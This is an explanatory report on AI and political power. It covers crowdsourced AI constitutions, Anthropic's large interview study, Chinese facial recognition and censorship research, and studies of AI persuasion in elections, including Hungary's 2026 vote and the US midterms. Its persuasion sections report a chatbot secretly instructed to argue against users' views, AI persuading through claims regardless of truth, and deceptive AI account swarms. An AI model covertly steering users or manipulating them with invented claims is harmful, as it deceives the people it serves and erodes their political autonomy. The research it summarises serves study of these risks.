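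They then ranked the remaining statements by multiplying the share of each opinion group that agreed. Pol.is had found two groups, so a statement with 95% support in the first and 75% in the second would score about 0.71. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that training would work as usual and they could compare the two constitutions. This meant a minimum score of about 0.723, so the example statement would have been excluded even if the first group was twice the size of the second and 88% of all participants agreed.

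*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles chosen by most participants would govern the AI. The scoring method lets the smaller of the two opinion groups block a statement by rejecting it, but it doesn't protect people who are too few to form their own group. If 5% of participants, spread across both groups, strongly opposed a principle, their votes would barely affect its score.

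About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and found that the two models performed equally well in language and mathematics, while the public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas they tested. The participants therefore influenced how an AI behaved, which is more than most experiments of this kind allow. But the model was experimental, and the votes did not oblige Anthropic to change Claude. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so they never decided what should happen when two conflicted, and Huang and colleagues left that to the model.

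Generative social choice produces several statements so that large minorities get one of their own. It has had a smaller trial, in which its inventors surveyed people about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of the 100 participants, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented by a set of five statements, although participants did not have to agree on which of the five a chatbot company should follow.

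### The 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Participants were Claude users who chose to take part, so their number does not make them representative of humanity.

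The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Anthropic says that for such studies, its researchers set the goals, Claude drafts the interview guide, and the researchers finalise it. After the interviews, Claude sorted the answers into categories and selected quotations, which people checked before publication.

The questions probably affected the results. One asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The words "for you" encourage a personal wish, and most people gave one. The largest category was doing better work, at 19%, and only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty. Claude put each person's hopes in a single category, so someone who wanted both a cure for cancer and more time with their children was counted under only one of them.

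When the interviewer asked about developments that would conflict with people's hopes or values, 22% raised the loss of human autonomy and 7% raised risks such as uncontrollable AI or human extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac named the danger, while Anthropic waited for Claude users to mention it. But an AI that reported the 7% as "what people fear" would give a very different picture of public opinion from one that reported the 73%.

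Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but they did not give the interviewees a vote on anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that some participants at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 warned that an AI interviewer has real power over the result because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to convey what people said.

### Agreement and authority

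| Experiment | Who took part | Who chose the questions | What the result decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 British adults | Researchers, from a list an AI had drafted | Nothing |
| Brazucracia | 267 Brazilian volunteers | Researchers, using two candidates' programmes | Nothing |
| Simulated Baltimore survey | AI versions of 1,271 residents | The survey's researchers | Nothing |
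| Uber consultation in Taiwan | Thousands of citizens | Organisers, with statements from participants | Nothing automatically, but the government used it |
| Public constitution | 1,002 American adults | Organisers, with statements from participants | How one experimental model was trained |
| Generative social choice | 100 people in a survey | Researchers | Nothing |
| 81,000 interviews | 80,508 Claude users | Anthropic, with Claude's help | Nothing |

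People who endorse a statement in a study know that it won't affect them. The British participants could approve a friendly paragraph about asylum without paying for housing or living near a new reception centre. If the paragraph were to become law, they would have more reason to study it, hold out for better terms or organise against it, and lobbyists would have a reason to join the discussion. The people who build such tools seem to expect this. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 57 participants in the Seoul workshop voted on 33 statements and agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

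Even an accurate statement of a group's views would not authorize the AI to act on it. Parliament could pass a law making the outcome of an AI-run assembly binding, as it can with a referendum, but the outcome's authority would then come from the law. The law would also have to specify who picks the subject, who may take part and how to challenge the result. The researchers did not have to settle these questions in any of the experiments, because nobody stood to lose anything from the results.

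Companies that run their own consultations have a particularly weak claim to speak for the public, because they choose the questions, own the AI that interprets the answers and decide what to do about them. In separate research, Anthropic itself found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

Some practices make this power easier to check. Team Mirai, a Japanese party with seats in both houses of parliament, accepts an AI's summary of a citizen's problem only after the citizen confirms it is right. The party's elected members decide whether to turn a popular proposal into a bill. Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymised votes and the code they used to select the principles, so anyone can work out which rules a different cut-off would have put in the constitution.

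## What AI has done for authoritarian governments so far

Authoritarian governments have used AI on whole populations for over a decade, mainly to recognise faces and censor what people write. The strongest evidence of what they gain from it comes from China, where the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of government purchases.

### Protests and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, which extracts events from news reports around the world, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 makers of facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023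 signed by police and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

Chinese censorship could have hidden some of the unrest, but Beraja and colleagues say that censors have generally left news of local unrest alone. They also got very similar results using a count based on Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

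Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it, but some other local change could have caused both.

To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has nothing to do with police budgets. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Police purchases also rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest that the weather helped to explain. Weather on its own, without unrest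 elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

It was harder to measure whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places where police already had more or less of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought four extra protests to a city would bring three.

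The effect was at least twice as large where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the police result does not merely reflect well-run cities buying more technology and having fewer protests, since purchases by these other bodies would then have shown the same pattern.

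This is good evidence that facial recognition suppressed some protests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Nobody controlled the weather, but people did choose where to buy police AI, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

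### What the companies gained

A security contract also helped the company that won it. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above average in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

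Before they won a contract, these companies were not producing more software than others or increasing their output faster, which suggests that the police weren't just choosing companies that were about to grow. Beraja and colleagues also compared them with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Security contracts led to 4 to 10 more products than the other contracts did, depending on the method.

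One likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its algorithms on huge amounts of street video, then use what it has learned in a product for shops. Beraja and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which unrest leads the government to buy AI, these purchases lead to better AI, and better AI strengthens the government. Autocracies have often discouraged innovation because entrepreneurs fear that the ruler will take their property, but in this industry the ruler's fear of protest encouraged innovation.

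### Selling surveillance abroad

China sells these systems to other governments too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies did, but less of it came from China. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18.2 deals, 1.6 of them with Chinese suppliers. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, 2.2 of them with Chinese suppliers. China's share was therefore about 9% of the deals in mature democracies and 26% elsewhere. Chinese exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, were not skewed towards autocracies in this way, and neither were American exports of surveillance AI.

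Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, while mature democracies were not. In the countries that bought it during unrest, elections tended to become less fair and less peaceful around the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no such decline in mature democracies that imported Chinese systems, but they did not show that the technology caused the decline elsewhere. A government already suppressing its opponents might buy cameras and harass candidates for the same reason.

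The list of deals comes mostly from company announcements and news reports, so it may omit secret sales. It also includes sales for ordinary policing, such as Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets, so a sale alone doesn't show that a government used the system against its opponents. Uganda is a clearer case. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), its government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests, and considered linking the system to its tax and immigration authorities.

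### Censors, courts and cameras up to 2026

The records in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before language models could read and summarise what people write. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes what has changed since. AI now does much of China's online censorship and can find and delete a banned post within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, which the law requires to censor their own users. The government is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, and prisons are also adopting AI.

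Speakers of minority languages had some protection from surveillance because companies had little commercial reason to build good models for those languages. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is now paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. They relied heavily on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the systems work.

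Censorship also reaches private messages. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Nathan Law, a pro-democracy activist from Hong Kong, reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that a man who joked about this on the messaging service WeChat could see his message on his computer but not on his phone, and that his colleague never received it. The story comes from a user's post on X, but another user tried the same phrase and also found it blocked.

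Facial recognition has helped other governments find individual protesters but has not stopped mass protests. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his privacy. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces. The government survived by having its forces and foreign militias shoot protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

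Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but bad at picking out unknown opponents. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system judges 99% of people correctly, it would probably flag all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people. Police would create new enemies if they arrested everyone flagged, but would miss more of the real threats if they raised the threshold for suspicion.

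Anastasopoulos and Lian think better technology can't remove this problem, though it could make the problem much smaller. A system that judged 99.99% of people correctly would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for officers to investigate one by one. Such accuracy would be hard to reach, because opponents change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. But a ruler who doesn't mind arresting innocent people can tolerate more mistakes than a democratic government, at least until the families of those arrested start protesting.

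### Language models that repeat the official view

China also controls what chatbots learn. Under a 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, a company must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". It must check at least 4,000 items from each body of data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. It must also test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Under China's rules for AI providers, content that "harms the national image" counts as a risk, so the tests cover political loyalty as well as safety.

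The techniques for meeting such rules are largely the same as those companies elsewhere use to make chatbots safe. In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that methods for preventing harmful answers can also serve censorship. Training a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb is technically similar to training it to refuse to discuss a massacre, so better alignment techniques can also help censors.

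A government can also influence chatbots it does not regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found material from China's state-coordinated media in language models' training data. They then ran training experiments and tested commercial chatbots. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the researchers saw similar patterns across 37 countries with different levels of media control.

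The comparison between countries is only a correlation, according to the paper's abstract, so other differences between languages could explain some of it. The training experiments are stronger evidence that state media can cause the bias. A government can have this effect on AI without intending to, because filling the web with its own version of events and removing others changes what a foreign company's model learns. The bias probably helps the government most among people who read only the national language, since they can't easily compare the answers with those in English.

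### What frightened people hide

Harari argued in 2018 that AI would help dictatorships because it works best with huge amounts of centralised data. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) replies that much of this data is false. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will manipulate it, and that an AI trained on it will learn from the manipulated version. Journalists and opponents can expose the AI's mistakes in a democracy, but officials in a dictatorship may keep acting on them, which can produce more data that seems to confirm them.

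Farrell fairly calls the claims in *Spirals of Delusion* "plausibility claims", since the essay does not test them. A 2022 episode in China's Henan province gives them some support. China's pandemic app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that when depositors planned to protest over a banking scandal, local officials apparently turned the depositors' codes red to keep them at home. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken the protest for a health risk.

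The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses ordinary people, the less its AI can learn about dissent, because people who fear punishment stop saying what they think. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Censorship AI became less accurate when people had censored themselves more. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Autocrats who want to recognise dissent therefore benefit from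 free speech in other countries.

Foreign data only partly solves the problem. Law points out that people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms, and says simulations have found that foreign data doesn't fill the gap. In late 2022, people protesting against China's pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to detect. But once officials recognise a new symbol, they can tell an AI to look for it. The data problem gives protesters time, which may be enough for a protest that spreads in a day but is less useful to a movement that needs years to organise.

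Yang's experiment measured how well a censorship model performed, not whether mistakes like these have weakened a government. It also predates today's language models, which were trained on far more uncensored text and may be better at working out what a new pun means. Even so, China's standard for training data creates a problem for its developers. A chatbot trained without text about a banned subject is unlikely to bring it up, but a censorship system trained on the same data would struggle to recognise it. The government would need to allow censorship systems to be trained on text that it bans citizens from reading.

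Harari has since raised a different worry about dictators in *Nexus* (2024). A ruler who relies on AI to detect disloyalty might come to depend on a system he can't check. If it reported that the defence minister was planning a coup, he would have to arrest a possibly loyal minister or risk being overthrown. He would also lack the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that help democracies correct mistakes (GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI* summarises this part of the book). The argument is reasonable, but none of these studies documents a ruler in that position. Human spy chiefs have misled rulers in the same way, so the danger would be new only if the AI were harder to question or replace than a spy chief.

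Yang's findings and those in *AI-tocracy* are compatible because they concern systems that do different jobs. Facial recognition relies on images of people's faces, which are harder to fake than opinions. A censorship model has to detect meaning that people are trying to hide. A ruler can therefore get better at stopping protests while knowing less about why people are angry. Suppressing small protests may leave the ruler knowing even less, since some researchers think news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials are hiding.

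### The people rulers still need

China's spending does not yet support the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's claim, in *Etzioni on AI*, that AI removes the cost of employing armies of informants and "watches everyone, all the time, for pennies". Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. He considers it unclear whether AI has reduced this spending. AI may have lowered the cost of watching each person while the government chose to watch more people.

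The closest evidence that AI is replacing people comes from the Chinese police. Beraja and colleagues found that departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In selectorate theory, this could slightly reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. But hiring fewer officers is far from automating the police, and the officers who interpret the AI's results may be harder to replace than patrol officers.

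Censorship also still depends on people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found that companies wanted them for the cultural and political judgment that AI lacked. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce this need, while Law expects human oversight to last for the foreseeable future. The advertisements show that companies were still hiring censors, but not whether they employed fewer than before, so they can't settle the disagreement.

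These cases also come mostly from countries where the ruler was already secure or the democracy was already weak. The export study found no damage to elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, but it covers sales only up to 2021, so it can't rule out that newer systems would help an elected leader dismantle a strong democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, identifies features that could make this easier. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, they argue that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and obscure who is accountable for them. An elected leader could use all three advantages, but would first have to overcome opposition from courts, legislators and officials, which Xi Jinping does not have to worry about.

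## Elections that rulers manage with AI

China holds village elections, but nobody there votes for national leaders. Most autocracies go further, with more than 80% electing a legislature or an executive, according to *Authoritarian Elections* (2024). Elections are risky for rulers. Good Authority's *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* estimates that a regime is about five times as likely to break down in an election year as it is two to five years after an election. Autocrats who hold elections anyway must expect to gain something, and AI could change both the gains and the risk.

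### Why autocrats hold elections

One way elections benefit authoritarian rulers is by giving them information, according to *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, a research review by Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009). People who fear punishment hide their opinions, but election results can still show a ruler which districts are hostile. The ruler can then cut their funding, buy their support or intimidate them before the next vote. In China, a poor result for a local official suggests to national leaders that the official is incompetent or unpopular.

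Elections can also split the opposition. If a ruler lets two parties compete and bans a third, the legal parties can win seats and some of the benefits of office, so they have a reason not to join the banned party's protests. After a crushing victory, ambitious members of the ruling party can see that defecting would be pointless. Elections also give citizens and foreign governments the impression that the regime has popular consent.

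Rulers can manage elections without falsifying the count. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party held power for decades until 2000, partly by rewarding districts that supported it. Villagers who expected the party to win nationally had good reason to vote for it even if they disliked it, because the party would decide whether their village got a road. Gandhi and Lust-Okar warn that much of the research on such elections comes from a few unusual countries, including Mexico and China, so it may not describe autocracies in general.

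### Rulers who prefer information to force

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent autocrats survive by convincing people that they are competent rather than by terrorising them. These rulers hold elections, tolerate some opposition and hide the repression they still use. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% of those who took power in the 1980s to 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who had first come to office through an election rose from 14% in the 1970s group to 56% in the 2000s group.

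Between the early 1990s and 2012, the share of elections in non-democracies with allegations of media bias towards the ruler rose from 35% to 58%. Part of that rise may reflect better reporting of bias, because international observers were also watching many more of these elections.

In Guriev and Treisman's theory, only a small, informed elite can tell that a ruler is incompetent. The ruler can censor the elite, pay it to keep quiet or drown it out with propaganda. Each option uses money that could have raised living standards, which the public does notice. AI could ease this trade-off by making propaganda and censorship much cheaper.

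Hungary under Viktor Orbán is one example. His party, Fidesz, won four two-thirds majorities in a row from 2010. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, attributes these victories to changes in institutions, a weak opposition and a widespread belief, shared by many dissatisfied voters, that nobody else could win. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies, including government agencies, paid for 87% of the political advertising on Google and Meta in Hungary.

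### The count, opinion and what the result changes

A ruler can manage an election by controlling the count, controlling opinion or making the result irrelevant. To control the count, officials report votes nobody cast or ignore real ones. This requires many accomplices, and opponents can expose it by comparing the tallies from individual polling stations with the official total. AI could replace some of the accomplices, but it can't easily hide a mismatch between the two.

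A ruler who controls opinion can allow an honest count, because enough people will vote for the government. Election observers may find little wrong. Guriev and Treisman note that observers tend to concentrate on the period just before the vote and pay less attention to policies that have disadvantaged challengers for years.

An election result can be irrelevant even when people vote the government out and new ministers take office, because somebody else still makes the most important decisions. To detect this, citizens would have to check whether a change of government ever changed the policies they cared about, since neither a recount nor an honest opinion poll would reveal it.

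### How AI could help, step by step

A ruler could use AI to forecast what each group of voters wants, satisfy enough voters to win, influence what they hear, and keep the most important decisions off the ballot.

Accurate forecasts of who can be won over would make elections cheaper for rulers to win. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and the ruler can count on 4.3 million of them. A ruler who can't tell which of the others are open to persuasion might give $300 to all 5.7 million, which would cost $1.71 billion. If AI can identify 710,000 people whom $300 would win over, enough for a majority, the cost falls to $213 million, about an eighth as much. The ruler would also have less reason to fund hospitals and other services for everyone, because only the cheapest extra voters would need to be won over.

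The saving depends on forecasts that AI doesn't yet make reliably. Simulated surveys are least accurate for small groups and new issues, and frightened people give AI false data to learn from. The ruler's own staff may also distort the information the ruler receives. Fidesz relied on friendly pollsters who kept predicting victory, according to Political Capital, and its leaders misjudged their opponent.

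Knowing what people want may help a ruler more in choosing which benefits to offer than in tailoring messages. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues found three studies that compared AI messages tailored to the reader with untailored ones. None showed a significant difference in persuasiveness. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models far weaker than today's.

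In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a possible outcome in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates therefore approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising state handouts, and whoever offers "the nicest material sops" wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and they also influence what the public believes.

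The oligarchs in this scenario don't have to falsify the count, or even care who wins, because every candidate is acceptable to them. The scenario depends on AI doing nearly all work, which would leave most people with no leverage except their votes. Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power.

Some oil states already resemble part of the scenario. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Elections in Autocratic Countries Have Upsides as Well as Imperfections* reports that rulers of oil-rich autocracies tend to ignore even worrying election results, because they can calm popular anger with payments to individuals. Autocrats without such wealth more often change policy after a bad result. Governments that lived on AI profits could ignore bad results in the same way as the oil-rich rulers.

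Her scenario would fail if a new party campaigned on the decisions that every other party kept off the ballot. The oligarchs therefore have to control nominations or keep voters from noticing that those decisions are missing. Whether AI could keep voters from noticing depends partly on how persuasive it is.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

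AI moved people 8.2 points further than members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues, been paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Some of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but still lost by 4.1 points.

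The advantage came mostly from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up. A ruler with a bad record could therefore still benefit from a persuasive AI.

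AI also changed what people did. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

When participants were contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A government would therefore have to keep repeating these conversations or hold them shortly before polling day.

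Other experiments have found that AI persuades well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in surveys of 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. However, people's views of candidates may be harder to change than their views of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

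### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In all these experiments, people agreed to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

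For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

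Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on a vote could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did show a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

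Suppose 30% of a country's voters use a chatbot that secretly favours the government, and it raises the government's support among them by 1 point. The government's national vote share then rises by 0.3 points (0.30 × 1). With 10 million voters, 30,000 people switch sides, enough to overturn an opposition lead of just under 60,000. That could decide a very close election but would not save an unpopular ruler.

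If the same 30% each had one open conversation just before voting and moved by 21 points, the result would shift by 6.3 points. But if only about 15% of the effect remained on polling day, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the shift would be about 0.9 points. The 21-point figure comes from a survey taken immediately after the conversation, so comparing it with an effect measured at the end of eight weeks exaggerates its relative size.

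### Why the results differ

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a message works only if people receive it and accept it. Laboratory experiments guarantee that people receive it. In the eight-week experiment, 40% of the people assigned to the biased chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even though the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

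Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the covert argument still moved only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the sentences about basic income totaled just 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Participants who used the covertly biased chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed its views harder would probably persuade more people per conversation but lose more users.

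Rival messages reduce the effect further in a real campaign. Experiments usually test one side's messages alone, but in a contested election both sides can use AI. If the governing party's and the opposition's chatbots are equally persuasive and reach the same voters, their effects should largely cancel out. If the government's chatbot reaches 30% of voters and the opposition's reaches 5%, the government keeps most of its advantage. The number of people each side can reach may therefore matter more than how persuasive its AI is.

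Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI suppliers could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign can buy the same models.

### Swarms of AI accounts

A ruler can use AI accounts to reach people where they already talk, without waiting for them to ask a chatbot about politics. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, vary their tone, adapt to people's reactions and pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often exposed themselves by posting near-identical messages at the same time. A swarm could avoid this because each account would write like a different person.

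AI accounts would influence elections mainly by creating false agreement. Suppose 30 people discuss a new tax in a neighbourhood group, 20 against it and 10 in favour. If 25 AI accounts join in and support the tax, readers see a majority of 35 to 20 in favour. Opponents may conclude that their view is unusual and stop posting. Citizens would then learn less from election campaigns about how many others share their view.

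Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could spread doubts about courts and election commissions until postponing a vote seemed reasonable. They present these harms as conditional. People ignore most of what appears online, and swarms would not change that. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This result is weak evidence about AI because those accounts needed human operators, but it is a good reason not to judge a swarm's influence by how much it posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, nobody had shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use.

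### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary is the best test so far of AI use by a government that already dominated public communication. Before the election of 12 April 2026, Fidesz and its allies filled social media with AI-generated videos. The one that caused the most outrage showed a girl waiting for her father to return from war, then his capture and execution. It received about 1.5 million views in total on two Fidesz pages. Other videos showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president.

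Fidesz lost heavily to Magyar's party, Tisza, which took 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of 199 seats. The Fidesz alliance took 36.3% and 52 seats.

The videos reached and confused many people. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, report a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in which 73% had seen AI-generated political content on social media. Of those who had seen such videos, 37% had at some point believed one was real. But 90% of respondents considered such methods in politics completely unacceptable. The fear the videos were meant to create did not spread. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to Political Capital.

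Fidesz might have lost by more without the videos. Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick*, written by fact-checkers, warns against judging the power of disinformation by who won. Fidesz also faced an unusually strong opponent in Magyar, whom Ésik (2026) credits with campaigning in rural areas and attracting former Orbán supporters who were fed up with corruption and the government's weak record.

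Fidesz used channels it did not own. Google and Meta stopped political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025, which removed much of the party's advantage in paid advertising. Magyar could answer on Facebook, where his 50 most popular posts drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. The election shows that AI propaganda can fail when opponents can reply and officials count the votes honestly. It is also evidence that Hadshar's scenario does not describe the present, since Fidesz handed out benefits before the vote and still lost to a party that had become a serious force only two years earlier.

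### The 2026 US midterms

AI was also far more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than two years earlier. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also claims that AI disinformation was "flooding" voters' feeds, but the count does not establish this, because an advertisement can use AI without deceiving anyone.

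Some campaign deepfakes make opponents seem to speak to the camera in videos they never filmed. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, made by the Republican Party's Senate campaign organisation.

Foreign operators used AI too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 invented news stories by seven imaginary reporters. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, also tested popular chatbots that year. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

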